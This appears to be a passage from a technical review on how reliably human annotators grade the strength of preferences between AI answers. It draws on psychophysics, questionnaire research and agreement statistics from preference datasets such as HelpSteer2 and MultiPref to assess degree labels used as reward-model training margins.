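The reports rank the pairs correctly by quality gap but distort the ratios and spacing of the gaps. The step from the second pair to the third is twice the step from the first to the second, but the two steps look the same size in the reports. A designer who used the reported numbers as target margins would give the widest pair a margin only twice that of the narrowest, although its quality gap is four times as large.

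In this example each doubling of the true difference adds half a point to the report, so anyone who knew the rule could reverse it:

true difference = 2^(2 × (report − 1))

But a second annotator who saw true differences of 1, 1.5 and 2, and reported them exactly, would give the same three numbers, so we can't tell from the reports alone which annotator gave them.

Reversing the rule would also magnify noise. If a report of 2 could easily have been 1.75 or 2.25, the corrected difference could be anything from 2.8 to 5.7. For a report of 1, the same uncertainty gives a range of only 0.7 to 1.4. The strongest labels would therefore get the least certain margins, and those labels have the most influence in the margin loss.

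### Ratings depend on the rest of the set

Compression can be the same for every item, in which case it is at least consistent. Allen Parducci's range-frequency theory, which he published in 1965, describes a less orderly problem, in which the same item gets different ratings in different company. According to the theory, a rating is a compromise between two ways of placing an item:

rating = w × range value + (1 − w) × frequency value

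The range value is the item's position between the smallest and largest items in the set, scaled from 0 to 1. The frequency value is the share of the other items that the item exceeds. The weight w sets how much each value counts.

Suppose that someone lifts weights of 100, 150, 200, 250, 300 and 600 grams and rates each from 1 (very light) to 7 (very heavy). The 300-gram weight is 40% of the way up the range and exceeds four of the other five, so its range value is 0.4 and its frequency value 0.8. With w at one half, the compromise is 0.6, or 4.6 on the seven-point scale. Now change the set to 100, 300, 450, 500, 550 and 600 grams. The range is the same, but the 300-gram weight exceeds only one other, so the compromise falls to 0.3 and the rating to 2.8. (These weights are invented, and the theory really applies to felt heaviness, not grams.)

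If people used the range alone, they would rate the weight 3.4 in both sets. Experimenters can test the theory by crowding items towards one end of a fixed range, and they have found the predicted shifts with lifted weights, patterns of dots, the sizes of squares, the sweetness of lemonade and the pleasantness of facial expressions. *How many calories were in those hamburgers again?* reviews research on the effect in shopping, where people's evaluation of a product changed when researchers added a more expensive one, or several others of similar value.

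The same arithmetic can change a degree label. For example, the true difference between two answers might be 1, and an annotator might divide the compromise into equal thirds for "slightly better", "better" and "much better".

| Batch | True differences in the batch | Range value | Frequency value | Compromise | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-ties | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, **1**, 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.85 | much better |
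| Wide gaps | 0.5, **1**, 3, 4, 5, 5.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.15 | slightly better |

With Meta's large target margins, the same pair of answers, judged by the same annotator, would get a margin of 3 in one batch and 1 in the other. The effect on the reward model is the same whether the gap really looks larger among near-ties or the annotator just uses the word "much" more freely there.

Widening the range of stimuli can also make it harder to tell apart those within it. Stewart and colleagues describe an experiment by Lockhead and Hinson with three tones at 58, 60 and 62 decibels. When the quietest tone was lowered to 54 decibels, listeners confused the other two more often, although neither had changed. By analogy, one terrible answer in a batch might make an annotator less careful about finer distinctions, though nobody has shown this in a study that compares tones and answers directly.

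### Ratings depend on the item before

Even within one set, people's judgments depend on the order of the items. In an experiment by Ward and Lockhead (1970), which Stewart and colleagues reanalyse, people identified tones by loudness. They overestimated a tone that followed a loud one and underestimated a tone that followed a soft one. Psychologists call this pull towards the previous item assimilation. Items further back have a weaker effect in the opposite direction, called contrast. Stewart and colleagues knew of no absolute identification experiment without strong effects of this kind.

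To explain them, Stewart and colleagues proposed that people have no usable long-term memory for how loud or high a tone is. Instead, a person judges the difference between the current item and the previous one, and adds it to the previous correct answer:

response = previous correct answer + judged difference + noise

Earlier differences slightly affect the judged difference. Suppose the last three tones were numbers 2, 8 and 6 in the set. The latest change is −2 and the one before it was +6. If about 11% of the earlier change is added to the latest one, as Stewart and colleagues estimated from their students, the judged difference is −2 + 0.67 = −1.33. The response to tone 6 is then 8 − 1.33 = 6.67 on average. The same cause therefore shifts the response towards the 8 (assimilation) and away from the 2 (contrast).

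Brown, Marley and Lacouture acknowledged in *Is absolute identification always relative?* (2007) that the model predicts most of the classic findings about people's choices, but objected that it does not predict how long people take to choose. They also found that people were more accurate after large jumps between items, which the model could not reproduce without making its other predictions worse. Stewart replied in *Absolute Identification Is Relative* that the model does predict this improvement if its parameters are estimated from the trial-by-trial data, although the predicted improvement is too small.

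Uneven spacing is also a difficulty, because handling it takes some lasting knowledge of the set. In *Relative Judgment and Knowledge of the Category Structure*, Stewart and Matthews argue that this knowledge needn't include the absolute size of each item. However, *Relative judgement is relatively difficult* reports two further experiments under a subtitle that begins "evidence against the role of relative judgement".

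Another result from Ward and Lockhead is also hard to explain if judgement is purely relative. When they changed the loudness of the whole set from one day to the next, people's judgements were biased towards the previous day's scale. So people must remember something about absolute loudness for at least a day, even if the memory is too vague for identifying tones. Sequential effects are well established, but their explanation is still unsettled.

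People may judge magnitude less accurately when nobody tells them the right answer. Without feedback, their previous response influences the next one more than the previous item does, and items further back also pull on it. Stewart and colleagues simulated 100,000 trials, replacing the missing feedback with the person's own last response. The information that responses carried about the actual item fell from 1.23 to 0.73 bits, while the information they carried about the previous response rose from 0.05 to 0.82 bits. These figures come from a model, but experiments with people show a shift in the same direction. Annotators seldom receive feedback on how strong a preference they should report, because there is no known right answer.

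### From tones to pairs of answers

Annotators compare two answers side by side, whereas most of these experiments show one item at a time, so the results may not apply directly to preference labels. Miller listed relative judgement first among the ways around the limit he described. Seeing both answers should help annotators judge which is better. It helps less with judging how much better, because that is in one respect still an absolute judgement. The annotator sees one gap at a time, and to call it "slight" or "much" must compare it with a remembered standard or with other pairs.

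Even so, the limit of about seven levels does not rule out the scales that developers use. Nvidia's six labels would carry 2.6 bits, 1 for direction and 1.6 for the three degrees, if annotators used them equally often. Miller's average is also 2.6 bits, so a typical person would have just enough capacity to use the six labels without error. The students who identified tones in 2005 conveyed less than 1.6 bits in total, so three reliable degrees may be more than some people can manage. A ten-degree scale would probably only look more precise.

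Answers also differ from tones in having many dimensions, which could make degrees easier or harder to judge. Pollack and Ficks varied sounds in six respects at once, and their listeners conveyed 7.2 bits, enough to identify about 150 sounds. But those listeners gave six separate ratings, averaging only 1.2 bits each. An annotator has to combine accuracy, clarity, tone and length into one label, and might weigh them differently from one pair to the next. The tone experiments exclude errors from this source, so they may underestimate the noise in annotators' labels. But people recognise kinds of things far better than they place tones on a scale, and a wrong date or a missing list item is a recognisable kind of fault. Annotators may therefore exceed some of the laboratory limits if their guideline ties "much better" to a definite error. There is much less reason to expect this when two correct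 answers differ only in clarity.

Dependence on the rest of the batch is the effect most likely to carry over to preference labels, because it appears in judgments of faces and consumer products, which have many attributes, as answers do, and because words like "slightly" and "much" have no fixed size. Written definitions might reduce it, but that is conjecture. The risk is greatest when batches differ systematically, for example if an annotator labels easy prompts one week and hard ones the next, or if the models improve over several months and their answers become more alike. In the second case, "much better" could mean a smaller gap at the end of the project than at the beginning.

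Sequential effects probably carry over to preference labelling in some form. In *Sequence Effects in Categorization of Simple Perceptual Stimuli*, Stewart, Brown and Chater found them when people sorted items into categories, which is closer to choosing a label than naming a tone's place in a set. The size of the effects is much harder to guess, because an annotator may read for several minutes between labels, compared with seconds in the laboratory, and the pairs concern unrelated prompts. In one experiment they review, the previous item had less influence when the sounds alternated between pure tones and hisses, which suggests that a change of subject might weaken the effect. A developer who stores the order of labelling could test for sequential effects by checking whether a "much better" is more common straight after another one. If each annotator sees the pairs in a different random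 order, these errors largely cancel when the developer averages several annotators' labels for each pair.

Compression should also appear in preference labels, since it appears with nearly everything that people have matched or rated, and the annotator controls the label. Rereading both answers may reduce it, as replaying the sounds and lights did. But long answers take time to read, and by the end of the second, the annotator may remember the first as closer to average than it was. Averaging labels won't remove compression that annotators share, and measuring their agreement won't detect it.

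## Questionnaire studies that compare response formats

The tone experiments suggest that people can use only a handful of levels, but a developer designing a labelling form needs to know how much each extra option helps or hurts. Questionnaire researchers have argued about this since the 1920s. They usually ask people the same questions in several formats and compare how reliable the answers are.

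### From 2 categories to 101

Preston and Colman (2000), in *Optimal number of response categories in rating scales*, had 149 people, most of them students at the University of Leicester, rate a shop or restaurant they knew. Each person rated the same five aspects of the service, such as its promptness, on eleven different scales. Ten of the scales had between 2 and 11 numbered categories, from "very poor" to "very good". On the other scale, people wrote any number from 0 to 100. Each person got the scales in a different random order, and 129 people completed the same questionnaire again one to three weeks later.

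| Number of categories | Correlation between the two occasions |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 0.86 |
| 4 | 0.89 |
| 5 | 0.91 |
| 6 | 0.92 |
| 7 | 0.93 |
| 8 | 0.94 |
| 9 | 0.94 |
| 10 | 0.93 |
| 11 | 0.92 |
| 101 | 0.90 |

Reliability stops improving at about seven categories. Error's share of the variance falls by more than half, from 14% with three categories to 6% with eight or nine. The two- and three-point scales were significantly less reliable than those with six to ten categories, and the 101-point scale was significantly less reliable than those with eight or nine. The popular five-point scale did not differ significantly in reliability from any other.

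All of these figures are high, partly because the places people rated were so different. A third of the respondents gave their shop or restaurant more than 80 out of 100 overall, and another third gave it 25 or less. People can consistently rate a good restaurant above a terrible one on almost any scale. Answering the same five questions eleven times in one sitting may also have fixed people's opinions.

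Preston and Colman also asked people how well each scale let them express their feelings. The 101-point scale scored highest, at 79 out of 100, and the two-point scale scored 18. Answers on the 101-point scale were less stable than those on the nine-point scale, however, so annotators who ask for finer grades may not be able to use them consistently.

Other studies disagree about whether adding response categories helps and, if so, where the gains stop. According to Preston and Colman, Matell and Jacoby concluded in 1971 that two or three categories were enough. A 1985 simulation by Cicchetti, Showalter and Tyrer showed reliability rising up to seven categories, but hardly at all from seven to 100. Lozano, García-Cueto and Muñiz (2008), in *Effect of the Number of Response Categories on the Reliability and Validity of Rating Scales*, recommended between four and seven.

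These recommendations don't translate directly to preference labels, because they concern ratings of one thing at a time. In a comparison, a two-option scale records only which answer is better. Nvidia's six options are within the recommended range, but they are split between the two answers, so they distinguish only three degrees of preference for each.

### What a coarse scale throws away

There is a mathematical reason to expect more categories to help. In *On the Information Obtainable from Comparative Judgments* (Bürkner, 2022), a person's judgement of a pair is the true difference plus normally distributed noise, and a set of boundaries cuts the result into categories. The paper works out how much Fisher information survives the cutting. Fisher information is, roughly, the inverse of the error variance of the best possible estimate, so losing half of it doubles the error variance. The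 share that survives is:

share kept = Σ (φ(s_k) − φ(s_{k−1}))² / (Φ(s_k) − Φ(s_{k−1}))

The sum has one term per category. s_k is the distance from the true difference to the k-th boundary, in standard deviations of the noise, and the outermost boundaries are at minus and plus infinity. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and φ is its density.

As an example, compare a plain choice, with one boundary at 0, to a six-option scale with boundaries at −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. The formula gives these shares:

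| True difference, in standard deviations of noise | How often people prefer A | Kept by a plain choice | Kept by six options |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 64% | 92% |
| 1 | 84% | 44% | 90% |
| 2 | 98% | 13% | 78% |

The last row is probably the best theoretical argument for degree labels. When 98% of people prefer A, one more vote for A adds almost no information about whether A is far ahead or very far ahead, while a label of "much better" rather than "better" adds a good deal. Bürkner finds that with ten categories the typical loss is below 15% under reasonable assumptions, though the loss shrinks more slowly when the boundaries are off-centre.

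The argument depends on the boundaries between categories staying fixed. An extra category can never do harm in the formula, because its imaginary respondent applies every boundary perfectly and without effort. But if the boundary for "much better" moves with the batch, as the experiments on lifted weights suggest, the extra information is partly about the boundary. Reliability dropped on Preston and Colman's 101-point scale, which hints that real people grade less consistently when the grades are very fine.

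### Graded comparisons of personality statements

Personality tests usually ask people to rate, on a Likert scale, how well a statement describes them. Some people agree with everything, and job applicants tend to agree with whatever sounds good. Test designers have therefore turned to asking which of two statements fits better and, more recently, by how much, which is psychology's version of the degree label.

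Brown and Maydeu-Olivares (2018), in *Ordinal Factor Analysis of Graded-Preference Questionnaire Data*, supply a model for such answers. Each statement has a utility t for each person, meaning how well it fits, and the person's judgement of a pair is:

judged difference = t_A − t_B + e

The answer depends on which thresholds the judged difference falls between. The error e allows for inconsistent choices, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. The utilities depend on the person's traits, so the statement "I am always prepared" has a higher utility for a conscientious person. An ordered logit model for preference labels has the same structure, but with logistic instead of normal noise.

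To compare formats, Brown and Maydeu-Olivares gave 595 psychology students in Barcelona 60 statements about five traits. They put the statements in groups of three and formed every possible pair within each group, which made 60 pairs. For each pair, students could choose "much more" or "a little more" for either statement, or "equal". The students then rated the same statements one at a time on a five-point scale. Brown and Maydeu-Olivares also reduced the graded answers to two options, to imitate a plain choice.

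| Trait | Ratings | Graded pairs | Pairs reduced to two options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuroticism | 0.918 | 0.855 | 0.780 |
| Extraversion | 0.928 | 0.880 | 0.811 |
| Openness | 0.883 | 0.800 | 0.711 |
| Agreeableness | 0.902 | 0.829 | 0.731 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.902 | 0.832 | 0.755 |

So recording the degree of preference made the test more reliable. By the Spearman-Brown formula, a test of plain choices would need roughly two-thirds more pairs to be as reliable as the graded test. This may overstate the benefit of grading, because the reduction to two options counted every "equal" answer as a preference for the first statement. Students forced to choose would sometimes have picked the second, and those choices might have carried some information.

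Ratings did slightly better still, because each pair reflects two traits at once and an error about one trait also affects the other. But the ratings also made the desirable traits look more closely related than the comparisons did, with an average correlation of 0.195 against 0.137 once neuroticism is reversed. Brown and Maydeu-Olivares suspect that students rated themselves a little too high on everything that sounds good. A consistent habit like this can account for part of a rating's reliability.

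Other comparisons of the formats were more favourable to graded pairs. *Moving beyond Likert and traditional forced choice scales* reports that ratings had similar reliability to graded comparisons with four or five options, but were more reliable than comparisons with two. In a survey experiment about people's values, *Scaled Paired Comparisons as an Alternative to Ratings and Rankings* found that graded comparisons were more reliable than ratings but took longer. Most people think that most values are important, so their ratings bunch together. Ratings of two good answers from a modern language model could bunch together in the same way, so the survey of values is a closer parallel than restaurants.

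Hiring tests are the hardest case because applicants have a reason to fake. In *Measuring Personality When Stakes Are High*, Lingel, Bürkner and colleagues (2025) simulated 960 designs for graded comparisons and found that more response categories generally raised reliability. Reliability also depended on the choice of pairs. It was good when half of the pairs combined a statement that indicates a high level of a trait with one that indicates a low level. It was lower when only a fifth did, or when none did and the researchers had not optimised the combinations. Simulated respondents never tire or lose track of what "slightly" means, so the result about categories is stronger evidence about the mathematical model than about how people would respond.

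### Eleven points for two brands of water

Market researchers often ask consumers to divide a fixed number of points between two brands. An odd total, commonly eleven, rules out a tie. In *On the optimal number of scale points in graded paired comparisons*, De Beuckelaer, Toonen and Davidov (2013) tested how far that total could be reduced from eleven.

In one study, 122 Dutch students chose between five brands of bottled water in all ten pairings. About three weeks later they judged the pairings again by dividing 5, 7, 9 or 11 points between the two brands. With 5 points the winner can get 3, 4 or 5, so the format has three degrees in each direction, like Nvidia's scale. With 7 points it has four, like the eight-point scale from Anthropic's early work. The eleventh question repeated the first pair.

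| Points to divide | 5 | 7 | 9 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degrees in each direction | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Students | 25 | 31 | 33 | 33 |
| Reversed at least one earlier choice | 60% | 19% | 15% | 15% |
| Made at least one circular set of choices | 8% | 16% | 3% | 3% |
| Correlation between answers to the repeated pair | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.89 |

De Beuckelaer and his co-authors concluded that 9 points work as well as 11, that 7 are acceptable and that 5 are too few, which would count against three-degree scales. But the study is better evidence against needing 11 points than against using 5. The 60% is hard to explain, because a student with no real preference has to lean one way under any odd total, and it isn't obvious why the lean should be less stable with 5 points than with 7. The group was also small (60% of 25 is 15 students), and the 7-point group did worst on circular choices.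 The researchers' measure of intensity hardly changed between 5 points and 11, so extra points didn't make people express stronger preferences.

The repeated pair is the closest these studies come to repeating a single degree label, but its correlation depends on both which brand students preferred and how strongly. If the students split evenly between the two brands, and each always preferred the same one but picked the degree at random, the correlation would still be 0.76 with 11 points and 0.77 with 5. Most of the observed correlations are higher, so the degrees were probably not random, but the correlations can't show how stable they were. The students also gave both answers in one session, when they could easily remember the first.

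Choices about bottled water may be unusually inconsistent because few people care about it, but Dutch consumers seem to be more consistent than most. In an earlier study of 14 countries that De Beuckelaer and colleagues describe, 10% of people in the Netherlands made at least one circular set of choices on an 11-point scale, compared with 44% in the United Kingdom.

### Asking for the best and the worst

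Best-worst scaling is another way to get a fine scale, and it doesn't require people to judge degrees. A person sees several items, typically four, and picks the best and the worst. With four items, those two picks determine five of the six possible comparisons, all except the one between the middle two. An item's score is the share of times people chose it as best minus the share of times they chose it as worst. If an item appears in eight sets and people pick it as best five times and as worst once, its score is 0.5.

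Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, used both methods to have annotators judge how positive or negative English words and phrases are. They measured split-half reliability by dividing the answers into two random halves, scoring every item from each half, and correlating the two sets of scores. With the same total number of annotations, best-worst scaling was significantly more reliable than rating scales.

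The finding supports the idea that people are more consistent when they rank items than when they grade them. But a single choice doesn't show degree, because a person who picks the best of four items may think it superb or only slightly better than the rest. Researchers can estimate the distances between items only after many people have judged each item alongside different sets of others, and the estimates depend on those sets.

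### Habits that a comparison removes, and one that it doesn't

Some people use a scale in their own way whatever the question. They may tend to agree with everything (acquiescence), mark everything high (leniency), favour the ends of the scale (extreme response style) or favour the middle (midpoint style).

A simple model shows what a comparison does to these habits. Suppose a person adds a constant c to every item out of generosity and stretches or shrinks all differences by a factor s. The difference between two items is then:

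(s·t_A + c) − (s·t_B + c) = s·(t_A − t_B)

A judge's general generosity cancels out when two items are compared. The judge's tendency to spread ratings widely or narrowly still affects the degree of the preference, but not its direction. Asking for a comparison therefore doesn't solve the earlier problem of judges who agree on the order but spread their ratings differently.

Leaving out the tie option doesn't eliminate a midpoint style, because cautious annotators then choose "slightly better", the remaining option closest to the middle.

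Brown and Maydeu-Olivares warned that styles like these could enter graded comparisons, but didn't measure them. *Moving beyond Likert and traditional forced choice scales* measured them and found comparisons less prone to response styles than ratings with the same number of options, but not free of them. The four-option version showed moderate extreme responding, and the five-option version showed weak extreme and weak middle responding. The paper recommends five options where extreme responding is a concern. That is some evidence against forms like Nvidia's, which also lack a neutral option, though Nvidia's has three degrees of preference in each direction and the four-option version has two.

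Comparisons don't remove every shared bias either. An annotator who is impressed by fluent prose will favour the more fluent answer, and this bias doesn't cancel out because it benefits only one of the two answers.

### A summed score is not a label

Nearly all the coefficients above describe scores that combine many answers. A personality test adds up one person's answers to many questions, and best-worst scaling adds up many people's answers about an item. A margin loss instead uses one label, or the average of a few.

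Suppose a single label has a reliability of 0.3. By the Spearman-Brown formula, the average of three such labels has a reliability of 0.56, and the average of forty has 0.94. A questionnaire researcher who averages forty labels could fairly call the format excellent, even though a developer who collects one label per pair would get mostly noise from it.

The Barcelona data allow a rough estimate of the reliability of a single pair from that of the full score. Each trait had 12 statements, and each statement appeared in two pairs, so 24 pairs contributed to each score. An average reliability of 0.84 from 24 pairs implies only about 0.18 for one. This understates how consistently a student would repeat an individual answer, because the answer also depends on parts of each statement's meaning that have little to do with the trait. But it gives a rough idea of how much a coefficient above 0.8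 depends on adding up many answers.

Personality tests and preference datasets also differ in what they are meant to measure. A personality test is meant to measure differences between people, whereas the developer of a preference dataset wants differences between pairs of answers and counts a difference between two annotators who label the same pair as error. To find out whether degree labels are reliable enough for target margins, researchers therefore have to test them on pairs of answers, with several people labelling each pair or one person labelling it twice.

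## Agreement between annotators in preference datasets

When several people label the same pair of answers, their agreement shows how much a label depends on the pair and how much on the annotator. HelpSteer2-Preference, the Nvidia dataset introduced earlier, is the most useful case because Wang and colleagues measured agreement before and after they cleaned the data.

The data company Scale AI supplied the three to five annotators for each pair, who worked independently. Fewer than 10% of pairs ended up with fewer than three usable labels, because some annotators skipped a pair or called both answers invalid. Wang and colleagues kept only the three closest labels for each pair and dropped the pair if those three spanned more than two points. For example, if four annotators gave −3, −1, 2 and 3, the closest three are −1, 2 and 3, which span four points, so the pair is dropped. They then dropped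 pairs whose average rounded to zero, such as −1, −1 and 1.

| Stage | Pairs dropped | Quadratic weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|
| All labels | – | 0.489 |
| Closest three labels, spanning at most two points | 10% | 0.843 |
| Average does not round to zero | 22% of the rest | 0.878 |

Wang and colleagues call the first figure moderate and the other two strong. They take the rise as a sign that removing outliers improves agreement, and the final figure as a sign that the data are reliable.

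### The same filter on random labels

The later figures are much weaker evidence about the annotators than they appear, because the filter selects for agreement and would raise kappa even if nobody had read the answers.

If three annotators each pick one of the six labels at random, there are 216 equally likely combinations, and 60 of them span no more than two points. In 54 of these, all three labels favour the same answer, and the other six are mixtures of −1 and 1. Among the 60 combinations that survive the first step, two labels for the same pair of answers differ by an average squared distance of 1.47, while two labels drawn from the whole pool differ by 8.6. Kappa is therefore 1 − 1.47 / 8.6 = 0.83. The second step removes the six mixtures, which raises kappa to 0.86.

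Real labels scored 0.489, 0.843 and 0.878 at the three stages, where random labels would score 0, 0.83 and 0.86. Only the first-stage score is clearly higher than annotators could get without reading the answers.

The share of pairs that the filter drops is also somewhat informative, but it depends on how many people labelled each pair. If the labels were random, the first step would drop 72% of pairs with three labels, 33% of those with four, and none of those with five. A pair with five labels always passes because at least three of them must favour the same answer, and three labels on the same side of the scale can't span more than two points.

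The filter can give a strong preference label to a pair that annotators disagree on. If five annotators give −3, −3, 2, 3 and 3, the filter keeps 2, 3 and 3, and the pair enters the training data as "much better", even though two annotators thought the other answer was much better. The average of all five labels is 0.4.

If the three labels left after the first step favour different answers, they average to about zero and the second step removes them. The three labels that remain after both steps therefore always favour the same answer, so the final kappa of 0.878 can't be evidence that annotators agree on direction. It also doesn't show that they agree on degree, because kappa still reaches 0.86 in the random example, where the degrees agree no better than chance.

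Leaving out pairs that people dispute can be a reasonable way to prepare training data, but the published agreement then describes only the labels that were kept. A new annotator who saw the same pairs would probably match the kept labels less well than those labels match one another.

### From kappa to reliability

The raw quadratic weighted kappa of 0.489 is roughly the reliability of one annotator's label, because this statistic is usually close to the intraclass correlation that counts differences between annotators' average ratings as error. The Spearman-Brown formula from classical test theory then gives a reliability of 0.74 for the average of three labels and 0.83 for the average of five. Reaching 0.9 takes about ten annotators per pair, at least twice as many as Nvidia assigned.

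Kelley's formula shows what a single label is worth. The combined labels in the dataset have a mean of 0.065, so the best estimate behind a single 3 is

0.065 + 0.489 × (3 − 0.065) = 1.5

A single 1 shrinks to about 0.5. If three annotators all give a 3, the estimate is 2.2.

These numbers rest on several assumptions, and some of them are doubtful:

- The annotators are interchangeable and their errors are independent. An error that everyone shares would count as agreement. In HelpSteer2-Preference, "slightly better" went to the second answer in 18.5% of pairs and to the first in 14.8%. Wang and colleagues suggest that stronger models may have written more of the second answers, or that people favour what they read last. If it is the second, kappa would not reveal it.
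- The developer averages all the labels. The formula doesn't apply to the closest three.
- Errors are the same size for every pair. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, argue that the certainty of a judgement depends on the prompt, for example on whether the task is clear. A 3 on a clear prompt should then shrink by less than a 3 on a vague one.
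- The steps between the codes are equal, and the step from −1 to 1 is twice as large as the others.

The estimate of 1.5 is also not a corrected target margin, because the scale runs from −3 to 3 and the shrinkage therefore accounts for errors in both direction and degree. A margin loss takes the direction as given, so only the reliability of the degree is relevant. That reliability could be much lower than 0.489 or somewhat higher. In the invented example of two annotators and 80 pairs, weighted kappa was 0.72 even though the annotators agreed on degree only as often as expected by chance.

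### Degree labels and separate ratings

Helpfulness ratings provide another check on the degrees. Annotators rated each answer for helpfulness on a five-point scale before comparing the two. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.90 between the difference in these scores and the combined degree labels. Strong preferences mostly went with a difference of 3 or 4 points, and slight ones most often with a difference of 1.

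The same annotators gave both the ratings and the degrees of preference, and they gave the ratings first, so the agreement between the two is weaker support for the degrees than it appears. An annotator who has just rated one answer 5 and the other 2 is unlikely to call the difference slight. If she misread one of the answers, the mistake affects both measurements.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) obtained the individual ratings behind the dataset, including those that the filter removes. Their paper, *Diverging Preferences*, reports a weighted kappa of 0.389 for the rating differences. An average of three such differences would have a reliability of 0.66. If the two measurements had independent errors, the attenuation formula would limit their correlation to √(0.74 × 0.66) = 0.70, even if the true values matched perfectly. The observed correlation is 0.90. Some of the excess must come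 from the filter, which removes disputed pairs, and some probably comes from errors that the two measurements share.

The correlation is far lower when people don't make both judgements together. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 graduate students in computer science judge 720 pairs of answers from Anthropic's early data. Each student graded how much better one answer was than the other and, at a different time and in a different order, rated the same answers one by one. The correlation between a student's grades and the differences between that same student's ratings was only 0.55. Averages would match more closely, because these are single labels, which are noisier than Nvidia's combined ones.

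Separate ratings nonetheless miss some preferences that direct comparisons capture. When two answers in the Nvidia data had the same helpfulness score, annotators consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. Raw kappa was also higher for degree labels (0.489) than for rating differences (0.389), as the formula for the reliability of a difference would predict. This suggests that asking for the comparison directly is more reliable, but the two figures use different scales, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

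### Other datasets

Unfiltered agreement in other projects is similar or lower. The MultiPref dataset has about 10,000 pairs with four labels each. *ResponseRank* (2025) reports that two of the four labels came from people with a graduate degree in the relevant field and two from ordinary crowdworkers. Annotators could declare a tie or mark a clear or slight preference. The last two columns below are calculated from the published kappas with the Spearman-Brown formula.

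| Labels | Raw weighted kappa | Reliability of an average of three | Annotators needed for 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2-Preference, degree labels | 0.489 | 0.74 | 10 |
| Dsouza and Kovatchev, degree labels | 0.43 | 0.69 | 12 |
| HelpSteer2, differences between ratings | 0.389 | 0.66 | 15 |
| MultiPref, degree labels | 0.268 | 0.52 | 25 |

The order of the rows isn't a ranking of the annotators, because the answers, instructions and scales differ. Dsouza and Kovatchev, for example, left "quality" undefined to encourage different interpretations. Their study is also a second example of the effect of filtering, since dropping the 13% of pairs on which two students differed by three or four points raised kappa from 0.43 to 0.72.

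Their figures are detailed enough to separate direction from degree. Kappa for direction alone was 0.40, with ties treated as the middle category. Two students made the same choice (A, B or neither) for 59% of pairs and opposite choices for 19%. Adding the degree, "a little better" or "much better", raised kappa to 0.43. If the students had picked the same sides but the degrees had been drawn at random, in the same overall proportions, kappa would have been about 0.36. The degrees therefore carried some information that two students shared, though not much. Part of it may be that students said "much better" more often where they agreed on the direction.

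*Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (Yan, Lou and colleagues, 2024) compared two groups' judgements of 209 pairs of answers. One group consisted of highly educated in-house annotators with several rounds of training, and the other of members of the public. Each group judged only whether the first answer was better than, the same as or worse than the second. The groups agreed on 70% of pairs and gave opposite judgements on 4.5% (about nine pairs), so in most disagreements one group judged the answers the same and the other preferred one of them. When the researchers set aside the "same" judgements, the groups agreed on 77% and gave opposite judgements on 6.5%.

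These results fit the laboratory finding that people seldom pick the wrong direction but are often unsure how far apart two things are. They don't measure how reliably people distinguish "slightly" from "much", because the annotators could not choose either. The difference between 4.5% and the students' 19% also shows how much agreement on direction depends on the material. Yan and colleagues used prompts on general knowledge, logic, tables and mathematics, where one answer is often simply wrong. Half of the students' pairs came from a collection about harmful requests, where people differ over what a good answer is.

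### When a new vendor changes what "better" means

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) presents a successor to the Nvidia dataset, with the same six labels and almost the same filter. More than 6,400 people annotated its 40,476 pairs. After filtering, kappa was 0.896 for general prompts, 0.894 for science and engineering, 0.897 for code and 0.857 for languages other than English. The researchers credit strict recruitment and quality control as well as the filter, but random labels put through the same filter would come close to these values.

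Kappa also depends on how widely the labels spread, so the lower figure for other languages doesn't necessarily mean that those annotators disagreed more. The combined labels had a standard deviation of 1.70 for other languages and 2.04 for general prompts. If individual labels spread about as widely as the combined ones, annotators agreed slightly better on other languages, with an average squared distance between two annotators of 0.83, compared with 0.87 for general prompts.

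The distribution of the labels is more worrying for anyone who wants to use degrees of preference as margins. In three of the groups, the most common combined labels were near −2 and 2, meaning "better" in one direction or the other. In the fourth group, which covered languages other than English, they clustered around zero. Scale AI supplied the annotators for the first three groups, and another company, Translated, supplied those for the fourth. The researchers suggest that Scale AI may have trained its annotators, deliberately or not, to give stronger judgements. They also suggest that the prompts in other languages may have been easier and the answers closer in quality.

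If one company's annotators gave smaller degrees of preference because their prompts were easier, those degrees are correct and the margins should be smaller. If they did so because the two companies trained their annotators differently, the same gap in quality gets a larger margin from one company's annotators than from the other's. Agreement within each company can't distinguish these explanations, because annotators who learned the same habit will agree with one another. A developer could find out which is right by having both companies label the same few hundred pairs.

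### Language models as annotators

Some developers replace human annotators with language models, which agree with one another much more closely than people do. Dsouza and Kovatchev tested eight models on the students' 720 pairs using perplexity, which is lower when a model assigns a text higher probability. They treated the answer with lower perplexity as the model's preference and the size of the difference as the strength of that preference. Most pairs of models they compared had a weighted kappa above 0.8. The models' labels agreed moderately with human preferences on which answer was better, but poorly on how much better.

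Annotators can therefore agree closely with one another and still match people's opinions poorly, as the imaginary annotators who judged by length did. The study is weak evidence about the judges that developers use today, because its largest model had 8 billion parameters and an answer can be predictable without being good. When the researchers directly asked four of the models for a preference and its strength, the answers from three of them correlated only 0.20 to 0.25 with the human labels, and those from the smallest did not correlate at all. More capable models may do much better.

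### Error or taste

All of the calculations above count disagreement as error. Zhang and colleagues argue that most of it comes from differences in taste. They found that annotators preferred different answers, with at least one annotator feeling strongly, in 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, each answer had at least one annotator who strongly preferred it.

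The researchers read a sample of these pairs and sorted the apparent causes, allowing several causes for each. These were the most common, together with plain mistakes:

| Apparent cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Refusals that differ in manner | 20% | 0% |
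| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

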